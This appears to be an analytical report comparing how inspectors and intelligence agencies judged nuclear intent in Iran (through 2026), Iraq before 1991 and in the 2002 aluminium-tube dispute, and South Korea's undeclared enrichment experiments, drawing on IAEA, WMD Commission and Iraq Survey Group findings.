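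On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing Khamenei and other senior officials. Strikes in the war that followed hit nuclear facilities, among other targets. A ceasefire took effect in early April, and in June President Donald Trump said that Iran had agreed to let Americans help recover its buried nuclear material once the war ended. He added that Iranian officials had "changed their mind a couple of times", according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S., Iran to jointly dig out Iran's buried nuclear material* (2026). By September the two sides were exchanging strikes again.

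On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The formal reason was still the old uranium traces. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* distinguishes that case from the newer standoff over the bombed sites, which involves much more material.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025. News reports still use that figure for the stockpile, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check it since. Under the agency's own guidelines, inspectors should verify such material every month. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the IAEA called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern". Since the June 2025 strikes, inspectors had visited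 only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

In the November report, the agency also said it was increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

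Iran says it has not suspended its obligations but cannot carry them out under military threat. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany called this "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented a visit. They complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In early December, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said there were no IAEA inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

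Before the war, a refusal to say where the uranium was would have been a strong sign of a weapons aim, but it is now a weaker one. Two governments have bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran has complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. A country would hide its uranium from those governments whether it wanted to keep it for bargaining or was preparing to build a bomb.

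### Two readings of the 60% stockpile

Iran maintains that the NPT does not forbid enriching uranium to 60%, and that it enriched to that level under the agency's monitoring. Both points were correct until June 2025. But the Board's resolution described Iran as the only state without nuclear weapons producing highly enriched uranium, and Albright and colleagues see no civilian use for what Fordow was making.

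One explanation is that Iran wanted something to trade, and an option to build a weapon if talks failed. In 2025 Iran International quoted an Iranian warning that when earlier threats went unheeded, "we increased 60 percent enrichment sevenfold". An official who cites increased production as a response to pressure is treating the uranium as leverage. Iran also made the material where inspectors could measure it, which is a poor way to prepare a weapon in secret. By June 2026 American and Iranian negotiators had narrowed their talks to four issues, including the stockpile, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026).

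The other explanation is preparation for a weapon. Paying to enrich uranium so close to weapons grade would be odd if Iran wanted only a bargaining position, because lower levels already worried other countries. Grossi estimated that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, though he added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. The archive strengthens this explanation because it suggests that Iran had once planned to make weapons from enriched uranium and had done some of the weapon design work that would follow enrichment.

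Until June 2025 the evidence fitted bargaining and hedging better than preparation for a weapon. Both explanations predict a growing stockpile, but preparation should also have produced signs of current weaponization, and neither the IAEA nor American intelligence reported an active programme to build a weapon. They might have missed the signs, particularly of small-scale modelling. Still, Iran had the material for several weapons and did not take the last step, which suggests that it was not just waiting for its uranium to be ready.

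The war has changed Iran's incentives. In April 2026 James Acton, the Carnegie specialist who had urged inspectors to ask "what" rather than "why", put the chance of an Iranian nuclear explosion within three years at 50%, mainly because a bomb might deter further attacks (Stallard, *There is a 50-50 chance Iran will detonate a nuclear weapon*). He said most of the highly enriched uranium is believed to lie undamaged in deep tunnels at Isfahan, whose entrances Iran had buried before the bombing. He thought Iran could remain a hedging state for a long time, or could build a weapon in a year or two if its new leader ordered one.

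Acton's figure is a forecast of a decision, and he said that for all he knew the order had already been given. Satellites might detect digging at the tunnel entrances, but Iran could also dig there to move the uranium to safety or hand it over under a deal. Converting the uranium to metal for weapon parts would be much harder to explain, but that work would probably take place indoors, at a site the agency has not visited.

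## Iraq: a programme missed before 1991 and a false alarm in 2002

Nobody outside Iran can yet check the judgements about what its government intends. In Iraq, though, investigators could search sites, read files and question scientists after American-led forces occupied the country in 2003. Their findings, and those of inspectors in the 1990s, show that outsiders missed a large nuclear weapons programme before 1991, and that most American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding it.

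### The programme next door

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. Its most sensitive declared material was highly enriched fuel from France and the Soviet Union for research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited regularly and correctly found the declared material in order, but they did not inspect the rest of the site.

In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi chemists were purifying uranium, turning it into metal and preparing it for secret enrichment. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* (2004), a volume by the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, lists these workshops building by building. It traces the secret programme to June 1981, when Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that might have given Iraq plutonium. Iraq failed to replace the reactor and turned to enriching uranium, setting up an office for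 it in January 1982.

Iraqi scientists studied almost every known method of enrichment. In late 1987 they began building a large plant at Tarmiya for electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter atoms curve more sharply into a separate collector. The United States had used this method for its first uranium bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people expected another country to choose it. A second group worked on centrifuges, using designs that German engineers brought to Baghdad.

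In January 1989 the electromagnetic and weapon-design groups became Petrochemical Project 3, or PC-3, a name that disguised their work. They belonged to the ministry for military industry, under Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, and the physicist Ja'far Diya Ja'far was their technical head. Construction had begun in 1988 at Al-Atheer on a complex where PC-3 would develop and assemble the weapon.

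By early 1991 the programme employed several thousand people, but it had still produced only micrograms of enriched uranium and was running a single centrifuge on a test stand. As a short cut, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to take the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting, enrich some of it further in a set of 50 centrifuges, and make one bomb. Inspectors would have discovered the loss at their next visit, but a government that wanted one bomb quickly might have accepted that. The plan failed because Iraq had not mastered the centrifuges, the recovery of uranium from the fuel or the weapon design.

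American intelligence had done little better than the inspectors. The *Case Study* (2005) of the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, recounts that in November 1990 analysts did not expect an Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme. One had existed for more than three years. After the war they concluded that Iraq "had been much closer to a weapon than virtually anyone expected".

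### Particles, defectors and seized papers

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave the IAEA much stronger powers in Iraq than it had anywhere else. The agency was to map the weapons programme and then destroy, remove or disable it. Iraq's first declaration omitted the programme. In late May, Husayn Kamil ordered officials to collect the equipment and papers that showed breaches of the NPT, and they moved this evidence from place to place to hide it from inspectors.

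Defectors told American intelligence about some of what Iraq had left out of its declaration. Laboratories found particles of enriched uranium in samples the inspectors took, and these did not match Iraq's declared material. In June and July inspectors seized parts of the electromagnetic machines, and Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. Iraqi workers then dug up buried equipment and handed it over for destruction.

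Iraq still denied that the enriched uranium was for a weapon. The particles showed that somebody had enriched uranium, and the machine parts showed how, but neither could establish what the uranium was for. In late September 1991 an inspection team found papers in Baghdad that described the weapons work. Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for four days to stop it leaving with them. After the team seized the papers, Iraq admitted that Al-Atheer existed, and the IAEA demolished it the following spring.

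Iraq kept playing down its centrifuge work as a small research project until Husayn Kamil defected in August 1995. Iraqi officials then led inspectors to a large store of documents and equipment at a chicken farm. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq appears to have been more cooperative after that. But for four years it had admitted each part of the programme only when inspectors already had proof, and American analysts remembered this when Iraq later denied having anything left to hide.

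### Looking for what a state leaves out

The discovery showed that inspectors could verify everything a state declared and still miss a weapons programme. It led to the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must describe its research on enrichment and other fuel production, even if the research uses no nuclear material. It must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and take swabs.

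At Tuwaitha, these powers would have let inspectors ask to enter the neighbouring buildings. The rules on mines and trade would also have covered a gap in uranium accounting. Iraq bought hundreds of tons of uranium between 1979 and 1982 but reported only some of it to the IAEA. It left out one of its two purchases from Niger, for example, and some 29 tons of uranium dioxide from Brazil.

The protocol would have helped less at Tarmiya, because a government hiding a plant would also leave it out of the longer declaration. Inspectors need a satellite image, a trade record or a tip to show them where to look for such a plant, which is why the IAEA now evaluates the country as a whole. The protocol also does not require a state to declare work on explosives and weapon design that involves no nuclear material. Such work was much of what PC-3 planned to do at Al-Atheer.

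After missing Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, American intelligence agencies resolved not to be fooled again. That was a sensible reason to look harder, but it later led them to disbelieve what they found.

### Sixty thousand aluminium tubes

UN inspections in Iraq stopped at the end of 1998. In December 2000 the American agencies still agreed that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards restarting its nuclear programme. In early 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes.

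The tubes were 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. Iraq wanted a very strong alloy, 7075-T6, and unusual precision. Its final specifications allowed an outside diameter up to 0.1 mm smaller than 81 mm but no larger, and an inside diameter up to 0.1 mm larger than 74.4 mm but no smaller. Iraq first ordered 60,000 tubes, and later sometimes tried to buy more than 100,000.

Albright (2003), in *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*, traced the order. Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which made and bought arms, gave it to a Baghdad trader at about $15 a tube. He passed it to a company in Jordan, which found an Australian dealer, who used a factory in southern China. The factory had shipped about 2,000 tubes when the United States intervened, and the Jordanian authorities seized them in 2001.

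When the dealer asked what the tubes were for, the Jordanian company told him that a Canadian firm would make them into flanges and pulleys for cars. The firm sent a letter confirming this. Albright later telephoned the letter's signer, who turned out to own the Jordanian company.

The story about car parts was false, but that did not reveal what the tubes were for. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing this kind of tubing for any purpose without UN supervision, so Iraq would have needed a cover story whether the tubes were for centrifuges or artillery rockets.

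### Centrifuge or rocket?

The rotor of a gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning tube, and strong aluminium is one of the materials that can survive the stress. The CIA judged in its first assessment, on 10 April 2001, that the tubes had little use except in uranium enrichment. The US Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, disagreed in an assessment published the next day. It thought the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons, although it had not yet found an Iraqi weapon that they fitted.

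By 9 May it had found one. Iraq made an 81 mm artillery rocket, the Nasser-81, copied from the Medusa, an Italian rocket designed for launch from aircraft. In 1996 IAEA inspectors had seen more than 66,000 tubes for the Nasser-81 at an Iraqi factory. The alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness that Iraq had declared for those tubes matched those of the tubes it was now trying to buy.

The two agencies disagreed about nearly every feature of the order.

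| Feature | The CIA's case for centrifuges | The Energy Department's case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Stronger and more expensive than a rocket needs | Iraq already used it in the Nasser-81 |
| Size | Close to some dimensions of two early centrifuge designs | Too narrow and too thick-walled for a good rotor, but identical to the rocket tubes |
| Tolerances | Much tighter than rockets require | Looser than Iraq's own earlier centrifuge drawings; inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when copying a weapon |
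| Protective coating | Iraqi officials may have thought rotors needed it | Unnecessary and possibly troublesome in a centrifuge, but standard on missiles |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which suggested a national priority | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances |
| Quantity | Iraq habitually bought too many, to allow for rejects | Far more than an enrichment plant needs, with no matching orders for other centrifuge parts |
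| Purchasing | Middlemen and concealment, as in the old nuclear programme | Haggling with several suppliers, as in Iraq's ordinary arms purchases |

The tubes' exact match with the rocket was the best evidence in the dispute. A centrifuge engineer could have chosen from a wide range of diameters, lengths and thicknesses, so matching every dimension of a rocket that Iraq already made would have been a remarkable coincidence. Iraq could instead have copied the rocket's dimensions as a disguise and accepted a poor rotor, but rocket tubes of this alloy were banned too, so the disguise would not have got them through customs. Ja'far made a similar point to American interrogators after the war.

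The two agencies did agree that engineers could adapt the tubes for centrifuges. According to the WMD Commission, this agreement led many analysts to see the tubes as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. On 8 September 2002 the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told CNN that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs", although they had another known use.

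The CIA also drew confidence from the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons. The centre judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rockets, partly because the walls were too thick. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser-81, although the Energy Department had published them within the government in August 2001. The centre later acknowledged to a Senate committee that light rockets typically use the same alloy as the tubes.

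The centre also argued that 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, because an army could fire that many in less than a week of war. But Iraq was making only about 50 rockets a day, so the order would have kept its factory supplied for years.

In early September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the exact specifications of the Medusa. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It paid contractors to spin some of the tubes at high speed, but did not involve the Energy Department's specialists. In the first test a tube spun successfully at 60,000 revolutions a minute. Faster tests in January 2003 at first seemed to show that the tubes were too weak, but after the CIA questioned the method, the contractors issued a correction that the CIA read as showing the tubes were strong enough. The Energy Department replied that the tubes had failed too close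 to working speed to run for years in a plant.

The one reasonable argument for an inefficient centrifuge was that Iraq had successfully used outdated methods before. The CIA made this point while acknowledging from the start that aluminium rotors would be a step backwards for Iraq. Electromagnetic separation was one such method, and analysts who had missed it had reason not to dismiss another old technology. But the argument explained only why a poor rotor might not rule out a centrifuge, not why the tubes matched the rocket.

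### The vote, the magnets and the letters from Niger

In October 2002 the agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate, the same kind of joint assessment they would produce on Iran five years later. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed on both points and thought the evidence pointed at most to a limited effort. Albright criticised the procedure because each agency had one vote, so agencies with no knowledge of centrifuges could outvote the department that built them.

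The Energy Department disagreed with the CIA about the tubes but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other signs, including attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, movements of former nuclear staff, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The WMD Commission considered this position flawed because those signs were much weaker than the tube argument the department had rejected. A department analyst later conceded that the department had not wanted to say before a war that Iraq was not rebuilding. The Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and the analyst denied that there had been any, but officials may still have adjusted their views without being asked.

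Some centrifuges use ring-shaped magnets to hold the rotor upright. Iraq had tested such a centrifuge before 1991, so its attempt to buy a magnet production line attracted attention. The agencies added in the estimate that many of the new factory's staff had worked on centrifuges. Those staff had actually worked on electromagnetic separation, which would have made them useful at any magnet factory. Intelligence reports available at the time linked the magnets to missiles.

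The uranium story involved letters that purported to record a sale of 500 tons from Niger to Iraq. An Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, and the State Department's intelligence bureau warned other agencies that month that they might be fake. The CIA's weapons analysts obtained copies only months later and kept reporting the alleged purchase without examining the letters properly. In January 2003 President Bush, citing the British government, told Congress that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

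An IAEA official exposed these letters as forgeries within hours. They contained forged signatures, misspellings and an out-of-date legal reference, and one mentioned "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. In April 2003, after the invasion, the CIA withdrew the reports that relied on them.

### The inspectors' answer in March 2003

The IAEA had by then resumed its work in Iraq, which lasted from 27 November 2002 until 17 March 2003. On 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme" (IAEA 2003, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*).

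The agency had checked Iraq's rocket explanation against the rocket's history. Iraq handed over design documents, purchase records and committee minutes. These showed that its engineers had first set the tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that successive committees had changed them as the project struggled. Inspectors found that requests to change the design matched the orders sent to suppliers. At the factory they found workers making rockets, and about 13,000 finished ones in stock.

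Iraq also had a simple reason for wanting the new tubes coated, since thousands of its old ones had corroded in outdoor storage. This explanation matched records that its engineers had made long before anyone asked about the tubes, whereas Iran's account of its detonators later failed a comparable check on dates.

ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were unlikely to have been meant for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have achieved the redesign needed to use them in one. The evidence on the magnets was less complete. Iraq had used magnets in missile guidance, electricity meters and field telephones, and none of the magnets it declared would fit directly into a centrifuge. But its engineers probably knew how to make suitable ones, so the IAEA planned to keep monitoring any equipment that could produce them.

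The agency that had missed PC-3 was right this time. It had gained the right to go anywhere in the country, and its staff had spent years learning who had worked on the old programme and where. ElBaradei also said Iraq had recently become more forthcoming, possibly because of growing international pressure. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

### Why the tubes were so precise

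After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not tried to restart it. It judged that the tubes were "best explained" by the rockets. The group found no design for a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminium rotor. It also noted that Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts from which it could have made better rotors.

The investigators did find that the rocket explanation did not easily explain why Iraq had gone to such trouble to import tubes that were better than it needed. Iraq had earlier made rockets from less precise tubes, and in January 2003 its army approved a design using rougher ones made in Iraq.

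Fear seems to explain why the specifications for the tubes were so strict. In 2000 the head of the Military Industrialization Commission, 'Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, set up a committee to find out why the rockets landed so far apart. Huwaysh wanted quick results and had a temper. Some participants told investigators that the committee had tightened the specifications without proper analysis, partly to look effective. The engineer in charge of production then made one requirement twice as strict as necessary to make sure the tubes passed military inspection. Officials could hold engineers personally liable for rejected parts and imprison those who could not pay.

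Albright provides some support for this account. The Baghdad trader who failed to deliver the first order faced the same choice between paying and going to jail, and fled the country.

A CIA analyst in Washington could hardly have guessed any of this. The analysts compared the order with what a competent rocket engineer would need, and the extra precision looked suspicious because they did not consider what a frightened engineer might ask for. The Energy Department came closer by suggesting that the engineers were inexperienced, which it could do without knowing about Huwaysh.

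### How the analysis failed

Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors, so the WMD Commission thought it reasonable for analysts to start from the hypothesis that he was trying again. It criticised the way they came to presume it was true. They began to look for proof that Iraq did *not* have a programme, which is almost impossible to find.

The presumption affected how analysts read the evidence. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the army's specialists called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA largely agreed. Analysts attributed the lack of other evidence to Iraq's skill at hiding things. Both an innocent explanation and a lack of evidence could therefore count as signs of guilt, which made the theory practically impossible to disprove. During 2002 some analysts worried that they might face another surprise like the one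 in 1991.

The Commission also found that officials received too little warning of how thin the evidence was. For example, the claim that Saddam was personally interested in the tubes came from one report by a foreign service, and two CIA officers at the meeting remembered the conversation differently. Short daily briefings made the evidence seem stronger, because a series of reports from the same source looked like confirmation.

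The Commission admitted that such mistakes are easy to find afterwards. Its criticism is justified for the tubes, because the Energy Department had identified the rocket seventeen months before the estimate, using information available to the other agencies. The criticism is weaker for the programme as a whole, because even a perfect analysis of the tubes would have shown only that they were not evidence of a nuclear programme. Analysts would still have known very little about what else Iraq was doing.

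### Concealment without a programme

If Iraq had stopped in 1991, why did it go on behaving as if it had something to hide?

Iraq did have something to hide, though not an active weapons programme. In 1991 it wanted to keep equipment and documents for use after sanctions ended. Husayn Kamil ordered officials to keep a complete set of nuclear papers, and Mahdi al-Ubaydi, who had run the centrifuge work, kept documents and components at his home throughout the 1990s. The Iraq Survey Group could not link al-Ubaydi's conduct after 1994 to any order from the regime. But several senior Iraqis assumed that Saddam would restart the programme once sanctions ended, and the government made it hard for its nuclear scientists to leave. This resembles hedging, except that Iraq's ability to build a weapon was declining as its equipment decayed and its experts left anyway.

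Sanctions gave Iraq another reason for secrecy. It used front companies even for everyday goods it was allowed to buy, so the use of a front company revealed little about any particular purchase. Iran, with which Iraq had fought an eight-year war, was a further reason. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors.

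Iraqi engineers inflated their results to please Huwaysh. On 6 March 2003 Iraq's monitoring directorate wrote to the IAEA that measurements of rockets made from the old tubes met the new, tighter tolerances. This was untrue, according to the Iraq Survey Group, but it was meant to show that the new tubes were for rockets, which was correct. Officials who are telling the truth about the main question may still lie about the details if they fear they won't be believed.

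The WMD Commission noted that only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of the decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy other weapons. It thought that even a spy who had reached one of these advisers would not have removed all doubt about Iraq's weapons programmes.

Obstruction was much better evidence in 1991 than in 2002. In 1991 inspectors treated it as a reason to search particular places, where they found machine parts and weapon documents. In 2002 analysts treated Iraq's general secretiveness as evidence about one shipment of tubes, although Iraq would have concealed that shipment whatever it was for. Iraq resisted private interviews with its scientists until the last weeks before the war, but it handed over the rocket records, which inspectors could check without trusting the people who supplied them.

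## South Korea: undeclared experiments without a finding of non-compliance

South Korea, a close American ally, had to declare much more of its nuclear research once the Additional Protocol took effect there on 19 February 2004. On 23 August, while submitting its first declaration, it told the IAEA that scientists at a state laboratory had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and never reported it. Inspectors arrived a week later, and by November they knew of other unreported experiments going back to 1979.

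### Two hundred milligrams

The figures below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), which the director general sent to the Board of Governors on 11 November.

| Work | Date | Material used | Result | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide | A very small amount at 0.72% uranium-235, barely above the natural level | Asked in 2004 after reading open sources |
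| Plutonium separation | 1981–1982 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, as reactor fuel | About 0.7 g of plutonium formed in the fuel; South Korea expected less than 40 mg in the solution its chemists obtained | Environmental samples from 1997 onwards; admission in March 2004 |
| Conversion to metal | 1980s | Natural uranium compounds | About 154 kg of uranium metal | Inspectors' visits in 2004; the August declaration had left some of this work out |
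| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 3.5 kg of that metal | 200 mg, averaging 10.2% uranium-235, with a peak of 77% | South Korea's declaration of August 2004 |

For the laser work, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon vaporised uranium metal and used lasers tuned to pick out the uranium-235 atoms. The product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235. Rafael Grossi later estimated that Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% could make as many as ten bombs, which works out at roughly 26 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, more than a million times the South Korean amount. A plutonium bomb needs kilograms of plutonium, and the fuel in the 1981 experiment had contained less than a gram.

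The 77% peak caused more alarm than the quantity. Kerr wrote in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program* that it was "theoretically sufficient for a nuclear weapon", and no power station needs fuel that enriched. But a laser that selects uranium-235 directly can produce a few highly enriched specks in an early trial, so the peak is better evidence of how well the lasers worked than of what the scientists wanted. The figure also embarrassed KAERI, whose president, Chang In-soon, had told the *Washington Post* on 8 September that none of the uranium was enriched much above the average level. The newspaper reported the 77% figure four days later.

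### Curiosity as an explanation

VOA's *IAEA says South Korea Made Near Bomb Grade Uranium* reported Seoul's explanation that ambitious scientists had done the experiments for academic purposes and without the government's knowledge. South Korea told inspectors that about 14 KAERI scientists took part in the laser experiments and that only the institute's president had authorised them. The work was part of a larger project on separating isotopes of other elements, such as gadolinium and ytterbium. Seoul said the plutonium experiment had served only to satisfy the scientific interest of those involved.

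Curiosity explains the laser work reasonably well. *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, quotes Jeffrey Eerkens, an expert on the method, as saying that a team able to enrich ytterbium could have enriched a little uranium on the same equipment just by changing the laser frequency. Researchers with a working machine might well have tried. But because the same equipment could be used for both, a lawful project on non-nuclear metals had also given South Korea much of what it needed to enrich uranium.

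Scientific curiosity explains the rest less well. The chemical experiment had an industrial aim, which was to test whether the process could produce 3% enriched fuel for power reactors. Curious scientists also had no obvious need for 154 kilograms of uranium metal. The laser experiments used 3.5 kilograms, inspectors found 133 kilograms still in storage, and the IAEA's report records no purpose for making so much. The agency couldn't confirm the total because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

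### Evidence of a weapons aim

Kerr recounts that South Korea had an earlier weapons programme, which President Park Chung-hee started in 1974. Park sought a reprocessing plant from France and a heavy-water reactor from Canada, then formally ended the programme in late 1976 under American pressure. In 1978 the CIA judged that he had wanted weapons technology but had put off deciding whether to build a weapon, which is hedging. After the programme ended, South Korea continued research on high explosives, and its laser purchases suggested to the CIA that it had a small isotope-separation project. The agency had no evidence of experiments with uranium.

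The chemical enrichment experiment began a year after that assessment, and the plutonium experiment two years later. Their timing makes them harder to dismiss as curiosity than the laser work, which came more than twenty years after Park's programme ended, under a different kind of government.

South Korea also had a record of concealing its nuclear work. In May 1982 it reported that the experimental fuel was still in the reactor, although chemists had already dissolved it. The next year it reported the same fuel as a discarded assembly that had never been in a reactor. IAEA inspectors found particles containing plutonium in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004. A South Korean official told *Arms Control Today* that there were no records and that the scientists had died or gone abroad.

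The agency asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It let inspectors in after the protocol took effect but did not allow them to take samples until it had submitted its declaration. Throughout, it insisted that the laser programme used no nuclear material. An embassy official said that South Korea had been under no obligation to allow the earlier visits, and the IAEA had requested them only as a voluntary "transparency measure". Even a lawful refusal can be informative, particularly when the laboratory is later found to contain what the inspectors were looking for.

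The Arms Control Association reported that a diplomat in Vienna thought higher officials had probably known about the laser work. The diplomat cited the number of government scientists, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive the agency. None of these proves that a minister knew. Fourteen people can easily work in a large institute without the government paying attention, and officials in 2002 may have repeated what KAERI told them.

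### Evidence against one

The small quantities rule out a hidden stock of bomb material, but a state that wanted only to learn the technique would also begin with milligrams. The lack of any known follow-up matters more, because a government preparing to make bombs would have wanted a larger plant at some point. The IAEA assessed that chemists had separated plutonium at the Seoul site only once, no later than 1982, and it found no sign that any of the experiments had continued.

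No one found work on a weapon to go with the material, either. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt saw no indication of military involvement in the South Korean experiments. He had headed the IAEA's safeguards department and was otherwise very critical of how the Board handled the case. Much of the suspicion about Iran, by contrast, came from links between nuclear work and military organisations.

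South Korea's alliance with the United States also gave it less reason to want a bomb. *South Korea Going Nuclear* (Moon and Shin, 2023) describes Park's retreat from his weapons programme as an exchange in which Washington set up a joint military command and cancelled a planned troop withdrawal. The CIA considered confidence in American protection the most important restraint on a new weapons programme. But Park had started his programme while American troops were in the country, so the alliance alone is weak evidence of what any later government wanted.

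South Korea cooperated well after its disclosure. Inspectors interviewed scientists, took samples and sealed the main parts of the laser equipment. The samples confirmed an average enrichment of about 10%. However, uranium that supposedly came from a former coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA announced in June 2008 that it had found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" and considered the programme entirely peaceful.

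A coordinated weapons programme in 2000 is therefore very unlikely. The evidence that the government did not know KAERI was enriching uranium is much weaker, since it is mostly the government's own word. But officials could have known and kept quiet without wanting a weapon.

### What the Board did

On 26 November 2004 the Board of Governors, in a statement by its chair, called the failure to report "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation (IAEA, 2004). The Board adopted no resolution, made no finding of non-compliance and did not refer South Korea to the Security Council, although many had expected a referral.

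The IAEA's statute helps to explain why the Board made no finding of non-compliance. The Board must report any non-compliance it finds, so the surest way to avoid a report is to make no finding. Goldschmidt thought politics played a dominant part. South Korea was then taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, and a referral would have been embarrassing. North Korea had already said in September that it could not discuss its own programme until the South's had been fully investigated. Also in September, two months before the IAEA completed its report, the US State Department said it did not regard the experiments as "nuclear weapons activities".

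Goldschmidt thought South Korea was clearly in legal non-compliance, whatever the Board called it, because it had carried out sensitive work with undeclared material over many years and had initially appeared to conceal it.

### A double standard?

John Bolton, then the senior American official for arms control, promised that the United States would not "apply a double standard" to South Korea. Gareth Porter's *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) argues that the IAEA did apply one. The agency issued its reports on Iran and South Korea in the same week of November 2004. By Porter's account, South Korea had committed every violation that inspectors had found in Iran up to 2003, and had enriched uranium to a far higher level than Iran had. Yet South Korea did not get "even a slap on the wrist", while the agency went on investigating Iran indefinitely.

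The quantities partly support Porter. Goldschmidt lists about 30 kilograms of uranium metal among the material Iran used in undeclared experiments, and South Korea had made five times as much. But Porter's claim that South Korea's enrichment could only mean an interest in weapons relies too heavily on the peak enrichment level. The week he chose is also a weak example, because in November 2004 the Board had not found Iran in non-compliance either.

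The best answer to the charge came from John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, in *Defining Noncompliance*, which compares seven countries on the factors he thinks the Board should weigh. South Korea and Iran had both produced fissile material (the kind that can fuel a bomb) without declaring it. But Iran also had a programme with possible weapons-related elements, it intended to produce fissile material on a larger scale, and it obstructed inspectors. Carlson answers "no" for South Korea on all three. On this view, the Board treated the two countries differently because a laboratory trial that has ended is less dangerous than an industry under construction.

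Carlson is generous to South Korea about obstruction, since it denied the plutonium work for years after inspectors had found traces of it. His point about scale is much stronger, because Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and nobody found anything comparable in South Korea. Even so, finding an "intention to scale up" requires a judgement about intent, which James Acton thinks the IAEA cannot make and should not attempt (*The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, 2009).

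Carlson and Goldschmidt disagree about how the Board should have handled that difference. Carlson wants the Board to decide whether a breach matters for proliferation before calling it non-compliance, because sending trivial cases to the Security Council would weaken the term. Goldschmidt wants the Board to find non-compliance first and then adjust the consequences. It had done so with Libya in March 2004, when it reported an admitted weapons programme "for information purposes only" and praised Libya for cooperating.

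Goldschmidt's approach suits South Korea better. The Board could have stated that the country had broken its agreement, which was a matter of record, and considered its doubts about motive when choosing a response. The case was not trivial even by Carlson's standards, since he argues that when a state intentionally fails to declare nuclear material, the Board should begin by presuming that the purpose was not peaceful. The state can then answer the presumption by cooperating, as South Korea did. Findlay found in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015) that no case had followed the prescribed process, so South Korea's was not the only one handled inconsistently.

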